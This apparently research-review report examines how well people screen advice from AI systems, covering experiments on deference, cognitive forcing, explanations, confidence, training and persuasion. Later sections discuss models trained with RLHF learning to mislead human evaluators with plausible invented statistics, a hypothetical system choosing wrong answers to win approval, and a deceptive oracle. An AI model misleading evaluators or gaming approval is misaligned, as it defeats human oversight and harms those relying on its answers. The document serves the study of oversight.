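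People did slightly better with advice from three AIs than from one. On the income task, they were right 73.7% of the time with three AIs and 70.6% with one. The gain was similar on the dating task, but there was no reliable difference on the reoffending task, and five AIs were no better than three.

Tsuchiya and Baba used the judge-advisor design. The table shows how often panels of three changed people's minds when the majority disagreed with them.

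| Task | Panel | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Split | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Split | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Split | 37% | 35% |

On the income task, people who had the correct answer kept it 21% of the time when a unanimous panel was wrong, compared with 60% when a split panel was wrong. But unanimity also made them much more likely to accept correct advice. Its main effect was to make people more willing to accept the panel's answer, whether right or wrong. With either kind of panel, there was no large gap between how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. The figures for wrong panels are less certain, because a unanimous panel was seldom wrong when the participant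 was right.

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the effect partly to pressure to conform. Some participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority, but on average participants rated the pressure from panels of three or five at only 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Most people may have treated the AIs' agreement as evidence, which would have been reasonable because unanimous panels were more accurate than the participants. Giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change how often people followed them.

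A single dissenting AI in a panel of five made people less likely to follow the majority on the reoffending and dating tasks. On the reoffending task, there was no sign that dissent helped them spot the majority's errors. They switched to a correct majority 35% of the time when one AI disagreed and 68% when none did, but they kept their own correct answers against a wrong majority no more often (50% with one dissenter and 58% with none, not a significant difference).

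### When deferring is the sensible choice

Some of this deference may be reasonable. If a machine is usually right, and right more often than its user, the user will generally do best by following it. Shaw and Nave accept for this reason that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

Suppose an oracle is right 95% of the time, and one of its answers makes the user suspicious. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this answer is wrong are:

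(0.05 / 0.95) × (chance of suspicion if the answer is wrong / chance of suspicion if it is right)

The first fraction is 1/19, so the answer is more likely to be wrong than right only if wrong answers are more than 19 times as likely as right ones to raise the suspicion.

Few suspicions are reliable enough to justify rejecting an answer when errors are rare. A user who suspected 60% of wrong answers and only 10% of right ones would have a d′ of about 1.5, higher than any group in Shaw and Nave's experiments. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, rejecting every suspicious answer would stop 30 errors but throw away 95 right answers. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, this user should accept even the suspicious answers.

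The more accurate an oracle is, the more suspicious a user should be of an answer before rejecting it. When 75% of the answers were right, the invented user with a d′ of 1.81 did best by rejecting about 62% of the wrong ones. The next table applies the same rule to more accurate oracles, again assuming that the two mistakes are equally bad, and that the user knows how often the oracle is right.

| Oracle is right | How many times likelier the suspicion must be for a wrong answer | Share of wrong answers the user rejects | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 questions |
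|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 62% | 96 |
| 90% | 9 | 38% | 62 |
| 95% | 19 | 24% | 38 |
| 99% | 99 | 5% | 9 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.2% | 1 |

The user's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is the same in every row. Fewer errors get through as the oracle improves, but only because it makes fewer. A sensible user screens less as the oracle's record improves, so a wrong answer from the 99% oracle has about a 95% chance of passing. This works well if all errors are about equally harmful, but poorly if the rare error is the catastrophe that human review is supposed to prevent.

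#### High stakes and decisive checks

The threshold for rejecting an answer is lower when the stakes are high. If accepting a wrong answer is 100 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold for an oracle that is right 95% of the time falls from 19 to 0.19. The user should then reject even an answer that raises no suspicion, unless something about it gives them good reason to trust it. But lowering the threshold helps only if the user knows in advance which answers would be dangerous if wrong.

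The argument also doesn't justify ignoring a decisive check. The students in the flight task knew that their gauges were always accurate, so if the gauges contradicted the aid, the aid had to be wrong, however good its record. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20 instead of the stated $1.10, so the tempting answer is wrong. Checks like these pass any threshold in the table, but the user has to make the effort to do them.

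Checking a machine's answers is harder to justify when the machine is more accurate. If each check takes five minutes and catches any error, a user will spend on average 100 minutes per error found when the machine is right 95% of the time, and about 83 hours when it is right 99.9% of the time.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a formal model of this trade-off between a machine's accuracy and human effort. Harvard D3 describes the accompanying field experiment, in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés. Some had no AI, and others had one that was about 75%, 85% or 99% accurate. Recruiters with lower-quality AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically. Collins recounts in *Human-AI collaboration* that those with better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé.

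Employers can pay people to stay alert, but the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon reported in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Suppose checking an answer takes effort a reviewer values at $1, and the employer pays only for errors caught. To make checking worthwhile, the reward must be at least $20 per error when 5% of answers are wrong, and $1,000 when 0.1% are.

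Even a willing reviewer may miss rare errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and argues that the cost of verifying highly accurate output can therefore rise. It also notes that greater accuracy may not reduce the number of errors that get through if the volume of work grows. For example, if AI triples the number of applications an agency must review and better screening halves its error rate, the agency will approve 50% more harmful applications.

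## What makes people better at screening?

Some remedies stop people from accepting wrong answers only by making them reject more answers, right or wrong. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) notes that attempts to reduce overreliance have sometimes backfired or replaced it with underreliance. A remedy improves screening only if it increases discrimination. Payment and ground-truth feedback together did this in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but an oracle's users will often have no feedback, so they need remedies that work without it.

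### Answering first, waiting and giving reasons

A "cognitive forcing function" is a procedure that makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where people use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early test of the idea with AI advice. They asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, and a quarter of them were wrong. In some versions, the suggestion and an explanation appeared right away. In others, people had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

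People followed 64% of the wrong suggestions when these appeared immediately and 48% when they had to go through one of the forcing procedures. Their overall accuracy barely changed (56% and 57%), so the procedures must also have made them miss some right answers. The averages imply that people accepted about 72% of the right suggestions without forcing and 67% with it. On those figures, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, a modest gain in discrimination. Some people who had to click to see a suggestion may also have avoided following a wrong one only because they never looked at it.

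The three procedures did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no special support to answering first. The judge-advisor experiments don't either, since everyone in them answers first and most people still screen weakly. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes, then see an AI's answer and decide again. When the AI was wrong, people gave up a right first answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When the AI was right, they corrected a wrong first answer in 200 of 481 cases (42%). Answering first did not make them selective, though the experiment cannot show whether they would have screened worse without it, because everyone answered first.

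A first answer protects people mainly when they are sure of it. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in the first answer lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42%. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* mentions 2024 research on exercises meant to bring people's confidence closer to their accuracy, such as thinking of an answer as a bet. The exercises helped people rely on advice more appropriately, but were not enough by themselves.

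#### Writing down a reason

The clearest improvement came from making people justify each decision. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in a data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from the language model GPT-4.1. The researchers had instructed the model to make four of them flawed. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misread what a result would mean, and one proposed a structure unsuited to a proposal.

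Of the 129 students in the main comparison, 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a brief reason for each choice. The students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that was not significant. These rates give a d′ of 1.31 for the students who gave reasons and 0.49 for the others.

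The reasons students gave were often superficial. Some who accepted a flawed suggestion wrote comments like "extra evidence always nice", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". But students who had to give reasons did not reject more of the sound suggestions, as they should have if they were rejecting suggestions just to get through the task. Perhaps the requirement helped mostly by making students spend longer on the suggestions. Among students who did not accept everything, those who gave reasons took a median of 297 seconds over the eight suggestions, compared with 121 seconds for the others.

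These students were judging changes to their own work, on a subject they were studying, and half of the suggestions were flawed. Someone asking an oracle about unfamiliar chemistry would have less to write when giving reasons, and would rarely see an error. Requiring the students to justify acceptances as well as rejections probably also mattered. A workplace that asks for reasons only when staff overrule the machine makes accepting easier, and staff might then reject fewer answers, both right and wrong.

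Other procedures have done less well. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review plans and drafts that an AI had produced for five work tasks, three of which contained a planted error such as a missing step. Some participants answered questions about what the plan assumed, some about what would happen if a step changed, some answered both kinds and some neither. People who answered only the questions about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who answered only the "what if" questions missed the most. These two groups differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from people who answered no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so users' opinions may be a poor guide to choosing a procedure.

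*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing procedures did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The procedures were especially ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who are also the most likely to accept an answer without examining it.

### Explanations

Seeing the reasons for an answer may not help people judge it. The best-known evidence comes from Bansal and colleagues (2021), who, according to Mishra and colleagues, found that explanations made people more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Other work suggests that this happens because explanations with no useful content can still increase trust, and because people who see how a model reached its prediction may study its reasoning instead of the case and miss a large error.

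Newer results are mostly similar. In the used-car study by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations raised acceptance of the AI's right verdicts from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change acceptance of its wrong verdicts (60.0% to 62.3%). People's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones (d′) rose only from about 0.27 to 0.35. The fullest display, which added the separate verdicts to the explanations, raised acceptance of both right and wrong verdicts.

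In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, and then an explanation. They became more accurate after seeing the prediction, but the explanation only made them more confident. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested a more elaborate version, in which a language model wrote an analysis to help people assess another model's predictions about income and reoffending. The analysis did not significantly change people's accuracy, or how often they accepted wrong predictions or rejected right ones.

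Explanations may work better when they point to evidence people can check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions together with an AI and found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. That figure does not separate the effect on right advice from the effect on wrong advice.

### Making answers cheaper to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of working it out themselves. According to *AI Watchdog*, their five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task.

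Finding a way through a large maze, for example, is slow, but if the machine draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A written description of the route would also be an explanation, but following it might take as long as solving the maze. On this account, much of the earlier research found no benefit because its explanations, like the written description, did little to make the advice easier to check.

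Consistent with this, Microsoft (2024) reported in a review of about 50 papers that overreliance can be reduced by explanations designed for verification, first-person expressions of uncertainty ("I'm not sure, but...") and an AI's critiques of its own answers. These make it easier for people to evaluate the output.

Quick checks matter more as machines improve, because people have to check more answers to find each error. When 0.1% of answers are wrong, cutting each check from five minutes to six seconds reduces the average time to find an error from about 83 hours to 100 minutes. A check that shows conclusively whether an answer is right, such as multiplying two proposed factors, also avoids rejecting correct answers.

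Someone still has to design the check, and the check must test what matters. A maze route that crosses no walls may lead to the wrong exit. If an oracle supplies both the answer and the evidence for it, the user also has to confirm that the evidence is real, which the lawyers who cited six nonexistent cases failed to do.

### Stated confidence

A machine could help people screen its advice by attaching a confidence level to each answer. These levels are calibrated if, for example, the answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But even perfectly calibrated confidence levels can be useless for screening. If 80 of the machine's 100 answers are right and every one carries 80% confidence, the confidence levels don't help the user identify the 20 wrong ones.

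An overconfident oracle can be more useful. Suppose another oracle is also right 80 times in 100, but states 99% confidence in 70 answers, of which 65 are right, and 90% confidence in the other 30, of which 15 are right. Both confidence levels are too high, but a user who accepts only the "99%" answers will accept 81% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of about 1.6. For screening, confidence has to be lower on average when the answer is wrong. Calibration still matters because a user who takes 90% at face value will accept all 30 of the doubtful answers. Without ground-truth feedback, the user can't learn that only half of them are right.

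Experiments give mixed results. Mishra and colleagues list several in which people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones after seeing how likely each answer was to be right, how uncertain it was, or where the AI tended to be accurate. Chen and colleagues tested six aids. Showing confidence levels was followed by one of the clearer gains in accuracy (p = 0.004), while showing questions generated by the AI brought no significant gain. However, only 18 people used each aid, and accuracy can rise without better screening.

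However, people in *AI, Take the Wheel* took little notice of the AI's confidence when deciding whether to switch. In the meal experiment, a message showing the AI's confidence when it was unsure did not help significantly more than an explanation alone. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study of animal identification in which showing probabilities brought no significant improvement and sometimes made people more sceptical.

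The same paper describes 2022 research in which people performed better when an AI overstated its confidence. This can happen when people reject good advice too often, because the exaggerated confidence leads them to accept more of it. The overstatement would do harm wherever the AI was wrong, and the improved performance is not evidence that people screened advice better.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that reliable estimates of uncertainty are harder to compute for language models than for older predictive models, and that language models often state fabrications as fluently and confidently as facts. A deceptive oracle could also state high confidence in its misleading answers.

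### Accuracy figures and advice that someone has reviewed

An overall accuracy figure helps people decide how much to use a machine, but not which of its answers to use, because the figure is the same for every answer. In *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) compared advice from algorithms, human experts and "human-in-the-loop" systems, which combine an algorithm's output with human judgment. People used all three kinds of advice more when they were told how accurate the source was, and they used the more accurate sources more.

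Separate accuracy figures for different subjects could help more. Suppose an oracle answers 100 questions on chemistry, of which 95 are right, and 100 on law, of which 60 are right. A user who knows this and accepts only the chemistry answers will accept 61% of all the right answers and 11% of the wrong ones. That is a d′ of about 1.5, even if the user cannot judge any individual answer. However, the user also rejects 60 right answers on law, and the method fails if the oracle's errors are spread evenly across subjects or if nobody has measured its accuracy on the relevant subject.

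Many organisations would have one person review a machine's answer before another acts on it. In one experiment, Cillo and colleagues found that people expected such human-in-the-loop advice to be more accurate than advice from an algorithm or an expert alone, but did not use it more. The results do not separate right advice from wrong, so they don't show whether people examine reviewed advice less carefully.

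How much a second reviewer adds depends on how well each reviewer screens. If two people each screened as well as the average used-car participant, judged independently, and both had to approve every verdict, they would let through 37% of the wrong verdicts but only 52% of the right ones. Discrimination would rise only from 0.31 to about 0.38. The gain would be even smaller if both reviewers found the same errors convincing.

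### Training

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues tested a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The workshop explained how language models work and fail, and had pupils practise judging prompts and answers. Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who had not attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. For each problem, the researchers suggested a prompt that was either good or missing important information.

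Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. They accepted 74.4% of the good ones, compared with 79.2%, a difference that was not significant. The workshop pupils seem to have told good prompts from poor ones better (a d′ of about 0.6 rather than 0.4), but the workshop's effect was not significantly larger for poor prompts than for good ones. School timetables decided which classes attended, so the groups may have differed beforehand. Choosing a prompt is also a different skill from recognising a wrong answer. After accepting a poor prompt, the workshop pupils asked follow-up questions more often (59% of the time, compared with 28%), which could help them discover that an answer was inadequate.

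Professionals with longer training can still be misled by bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted the chatbot, and those given the flawed suggestions had significantly lower diagnostic scores.

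Some of that gap must come from good suggestions helping the first group, as well as bad ones harming the second. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have reduced the harm. But it did not prevent the harm, even though the doctors knew both medicine and the failings of language models.

General knowledge about AI may not make people steadily more cautious, either. In ten experiments with 1,428 people, Leffrang (2025, *Imperfections of Machine Learning*) found that AI literacy could have a non-linear relationship with algorithm aversion. Telling people about an algorithm's imperfections sometimes made them less averse to it. A course on how machines fail could therefore make some students more willing to accept a machine's answers.

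### Subject knowledge

Knowing the subject gives people grounds for rejecting a wrong answer. Participants in the used-car study who knew more about cars overrode more of the AI's wrong verdicts. But experts may also reject advice because they trust their own judgment, as the national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' study seem to have done.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was right and came without an explanation, tutors gave a wrong answer 20.6% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the online recruits. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the tutors' extra mistakes probably came from resisting good advice. Written reasoning from the AI reduced such mistakes overall. The gap between the groups was not significant when the AI gave only reasoning, but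 it remained when the AI highlighted parts of the text, with or without reasoning.

Written reasoning seems to have helped here by making people more accepting. That may benefit experts who reject too much advice, but novices who already accept too much may need to become more sceptical. An organisation should therefore find out which mistake its reviewers make before choosing a remedy. The only way to do so is to test them on answers it already knows to be right or wrong.

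### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Acceptance of right answers | Acceptance of wrong answers | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first, waiting or clicking to see advice | Fell from about 72% to 67% (calculated from averages) | Fell from 64% to 48% | Moderate: one experiment with 199 people, but a later failure with 373 |
| Writing a reason for each decision | 81% without, 86% with (not significant) | Fell from 65% to 41% | Promising: one randomised experiment with 129 students |
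| Questions about an AI's plan | No reliable change | No reliable change | Weak: one experiment with 214 people |
| Written explanations | Rose from 70% to 75% | 60% without, 62% with (not significant) | Fairly strong that ordinary explanations do little for screening |
| Explanations plus separate verdicts | Rose from 68% to 77% | Rose from 56% to 65% | Moderate: one experiment with 240 people |
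| Explanations that make checking easier than solving | Not reported separately | Fell | Fairly strong: five studies with 731 people |
| Confidence in each answer | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed: depends on whether confidence is lower for wrong answers |
| One accuracy figure for the source | Overall use rose | Not reported separately | Weak on screening: one study |
| Two-hour workshop | 79% without, 74% with (not significant) | Fell from 67% to 52% | Weak: 116 pupils, not randomised, judging prompts |
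| Subject knowledge | Lower among tutors than lay people | Lower among people who knew more about cars | Moderate, from separate studies |
| Prior review by another person | Overall use did not rise | Not reported separately | Weak on screening: one study |

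## Do the findings apply to a machine that knows more than its user?

In the experiments so far, the researchers already knew the answers to their questions, which were about used cars, historical dates and small details in films. Someone consulting a very capable machine may ask how to treat a rare disease or whether a new alloy will crack, and perhaps no human knows the answer. Some differences between the two situations suggest that people would screen advice better in practice than in the laboratory, while others suggest that they would do worse.

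### Why the laboratory may exaggerate the danger

Participants had little reason to be careful. A wrong answer about a film cost ten cents at most, and a wrong judgment about a used car cost nothing. Even ten cents made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that access to AI reduces people's willingness, not their ability, to use their own judgment. They also cite work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who were accountable for their accuracy less often followed an automated aid when it was wrong. A doctor who has to defend a decision afterwards should therefore do better than a volunteer in an online survey, if the doctor could find the error by trying harder.

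Researchers also chose questions that people would get wrong. Jones and colleagues wanted low accuracy, and in a trial run 90 students got 47% of the two-option questions right, slightly worse than guessing. Marcoccia and colleagues chose film details that would make the AI err, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right. These choices exaggerate how often an ordinary user meets a wrong answer. But an oracle would normally be asked hard questions, so in that respect the experiments may be more realistic than they look.

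Outside the laboratory, people can look things up. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use Google or textbooks, and excluded those who admitted consulting other sources. In the first experiment, the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes. A company deciding whether to use a new alloy would have months, and could ask its own engineers, hire another firm to repeat the calculations and test a sample until it broke.

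Delay can help too, because a false belief may fade or be corrected before anybody acts on it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model could raise their belief substantially, but later corrections reversed the effect. Such corrections depend on someone knowing that they are needed.

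### Persuasion outside experiments

Chatbots change people's minds in experiments but seem to have had little effect on elections. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this is because persuasion experiments guarantee the chatbot an audience. Participants sign up, read long messages and probably don't hold their views very strongly. When one American campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, only 1.7% of those targeted replied.

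*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that supports this argument. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

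Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. Their result is also somewhat reassuring about an oracle that slips a political slant into answers on other subjects, but less so about the answers themselves. People who question an oracle have asked for its answer and intend to use it, so their situation is closer to the open conversation than to the covert remarks. The participants also started with a view on the policy, while an oracle's user may have no view to defend.

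### How persuasive capable models are

The strongest evidence on open conversations is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations, most about British policy, with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by about 13.

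Even after the debaters were coached with the AI that had beaten them, the AI remained more persuasive. Its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in its conversations also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims persuaded people more.

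Claims did not have to be true to persuade people, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. This was a direct test of screening, and people almost completely failed it. However, they had only minutes to read dozens of claims and no stake in being right about the policy.

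The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later. This fading matters a good deal for elections but not much for a user who acts on an answer the same day. In a separate experiment, people chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 for professional fundraisers, so its influence extended to small immediate actions.

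Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the truth either. Their models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, and participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the theory than against it. But the people who built the system could change this. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try. These safeguards act on the model, and users would need them most when their own judgment fails.

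#### Arguing back and being warned

People may also resist a machine less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw no point in disputing it. If users treat an oracle the same way, they will raise fewer of the objections that might expose a bad answer.

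Warnings have had mixed results. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy belief did not detectably make the AI less persuasive, although the data do not rule out a moderate reduction. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that showing people both the chatbot's intent and its exact instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues tested. This may have worked because the exact instructions told people which conclusion the chatbot was pushing. The investors who learned only that a chatbot belonged to a bank did not know which fund the bank preferred, and that warning had no effect. If an oracle misled people for reasons nobody had discovered, nobody could tell its users which conclusion it was pushing.

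### Training that rewards approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, this training may make the model's wrong answers more convincing.

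Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks and had people judge the output. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, with the model's argument in front of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The table shows how often people accepted wrong output.

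| Task | What the training rewarded | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted ratings of arguments on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users in general | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate. In the first version of the reading task, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The models' arguments, which had often contained contradictions or irrelevant evidence, became consistent and included plausible but invented statistics. Their faulty programs became harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' output, so they had not simply become lazier.

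Later work has weakened this evidence. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code for the experiments. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could not identify the right answers. The model being trained saw such a short extract that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. It could therefore improve its score only by making its answers sound right. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators cannot check everything.

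Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then reran one version of the reading task with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the score no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance and still did not fall, so the original result may depend on several details. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They consider the general risk plausible and say something similar has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

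The corrected experiment gives some grounds for optimism, because the model learned to answer correctly when it could and when the reward could reflect correctness. The flawed version is closer to the situation that worries people about oracles. A person rating an answer about an unfamiliar protein, like a reward model that has not read the passage, can reward only how good the answer sounds. Experiments on small models from 2023 cannot settle whether training then produces convincing errors in a much more capable model, and the question remains open.

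The London School of Economics reports on a study in which chatbots trained to persuade were up to 51% more convincing than chatbots without that training. Arguments packed with information were the most persuasive, and they also tended to be less accurate.

### Errors that the user cannot see

A careful user can find some errors. One question in Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment was whether a billiard ball or an Earth of the same size would be smoother. In 11 conversations, the language model argued for the right answer but got the height of Mount Everest at that scale wrong, which anyone with a calculator could have noticed. For example, it gave 0.15 millimetres instead of about 0.04.

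Some falsehoods are also hard to defend. Another question was when a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half the size it will be on day 10. The answer is day 9, and models told to argue for day 5 gave up in 54% of conversations. On 11 of the 30 questions, no model gave up.

Asking a machine the same question again can expose a random error, because the machine will probably not make the same one twice. But an error that comes from a false assumption in the training data, or from a system selecting answers for their effect on the user, will recur each time with the same supporting argument, so asking again does not expose it.

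If the user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, discrimination (d′) is zero, and the user accepts both equally often. People in several of the experiments were already close to this. In Jones and colleagues' data, true claims had almost no advantage over false ones when people were unsure of their own answer. People would usually be unsure of their own answer to a question that only an oracle can answer.

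A system that chooses answers to win the user's approval could make matters worse than that. A user with a d′ of 1.81, far better than people managed in most of these experiments, would find a right answer more convincing than a wrong one 90% of the time. Suppose the system can produce the right answer and 99 different wrong ones, and shows whichever the user will find most convincing. If the user's impressions of the answers are independent, the system will show the right one only 26% of the time. This happens without any decline in the user's judgment, because the system searches for wrong answers that the user will find convincing.

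Training on human approval does not search this thoroughly, and many questions do not have 99 plausible wrong answers. But the example still shows why a rate measured on honest mistakes may not apply to answers that a capable system has selected to please. Most of the experiments used assigned falsehoods or ordinary errors, so their results probably apply more to an oracle that makes mistakes than to one that deceives.

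### Why occasional screening fails over many uses

An experiment usually ends after a few decisions, but an organisation might put thousands of questions to an oracle. Suppose that 1% of the answers are bad, and that the user acts on 61% of the bad ones, the share of wrong verdicts that people accepted in the used-car experiment. Each question then has a 0.61% chance of leading to a bad act. Over 1,000 questions, the user should expect about six. If the questions are independent, the chance of at least one is:

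1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.61)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.998

The chance passes one half after 114 questions. The table shows how the result changes with better machines and better users.

| Bad answers | Share of bad answers accepted | Expected bad acts in 1,000 questions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 61% | 6.1 | 99.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 1 | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 0.6 | 46% |

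Even the students who wrote down their reasons accepted 41% of flawed suggestions, which would mean about four bad acts over 1,000 questions. To keep the chance of any bad act below 1% over the same number of questions, a user would have to catch 99.9% of the bad answers, far more than any group in these experiments caught.

The calculation treats the 61% as fixed. It could be lower if a bad act has visible results, since the user may then stop trusting the machine after the first one. It could also be higher, because it makes sense to defer more to a more accurate machine. Users also don't always act on the answers they accept. If colleagues or physical tests stop nine out of ten of the bad answers the user accepts, the expected number falls to 0.6 and the chance of at least one to 46%.

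Whether the errors are independent matters more. Suppose all ten bad answers come from the same false assumption about a material, and the user either recognises it every time or never does. The expected number of bad acts is still 6.1, but there is a 39% chance of none and a 61% chance of ten. If a single bad act would be a disaster, this is better than independent errors, which make at least one bad act almost certain. It is worse if ten faulty parts in one bridge do more harm than ten in separate bridges. Errors can also be linked across users. If a million people receive the same wrong answer, one of them may notice and warn the rest, or they may all act on it before anyone spots the error.

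Whether six bad acts in 1,000 are tolerable depends mainly on whether people can recover from them. Suppose again that a right answer saves an hour of work and a wrong one wastes 50. A user who accepts 72% of the 990 right answers, as people did in the used-car experiment, saves about 710 hours and loses about 305, so the oracle is well worth using. But if one of the six bad acts released a dangerous organism or gave a hostile system control of its own computers, the hours saved could not make up for it. For acts like these, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one occurs, which rises with every question.
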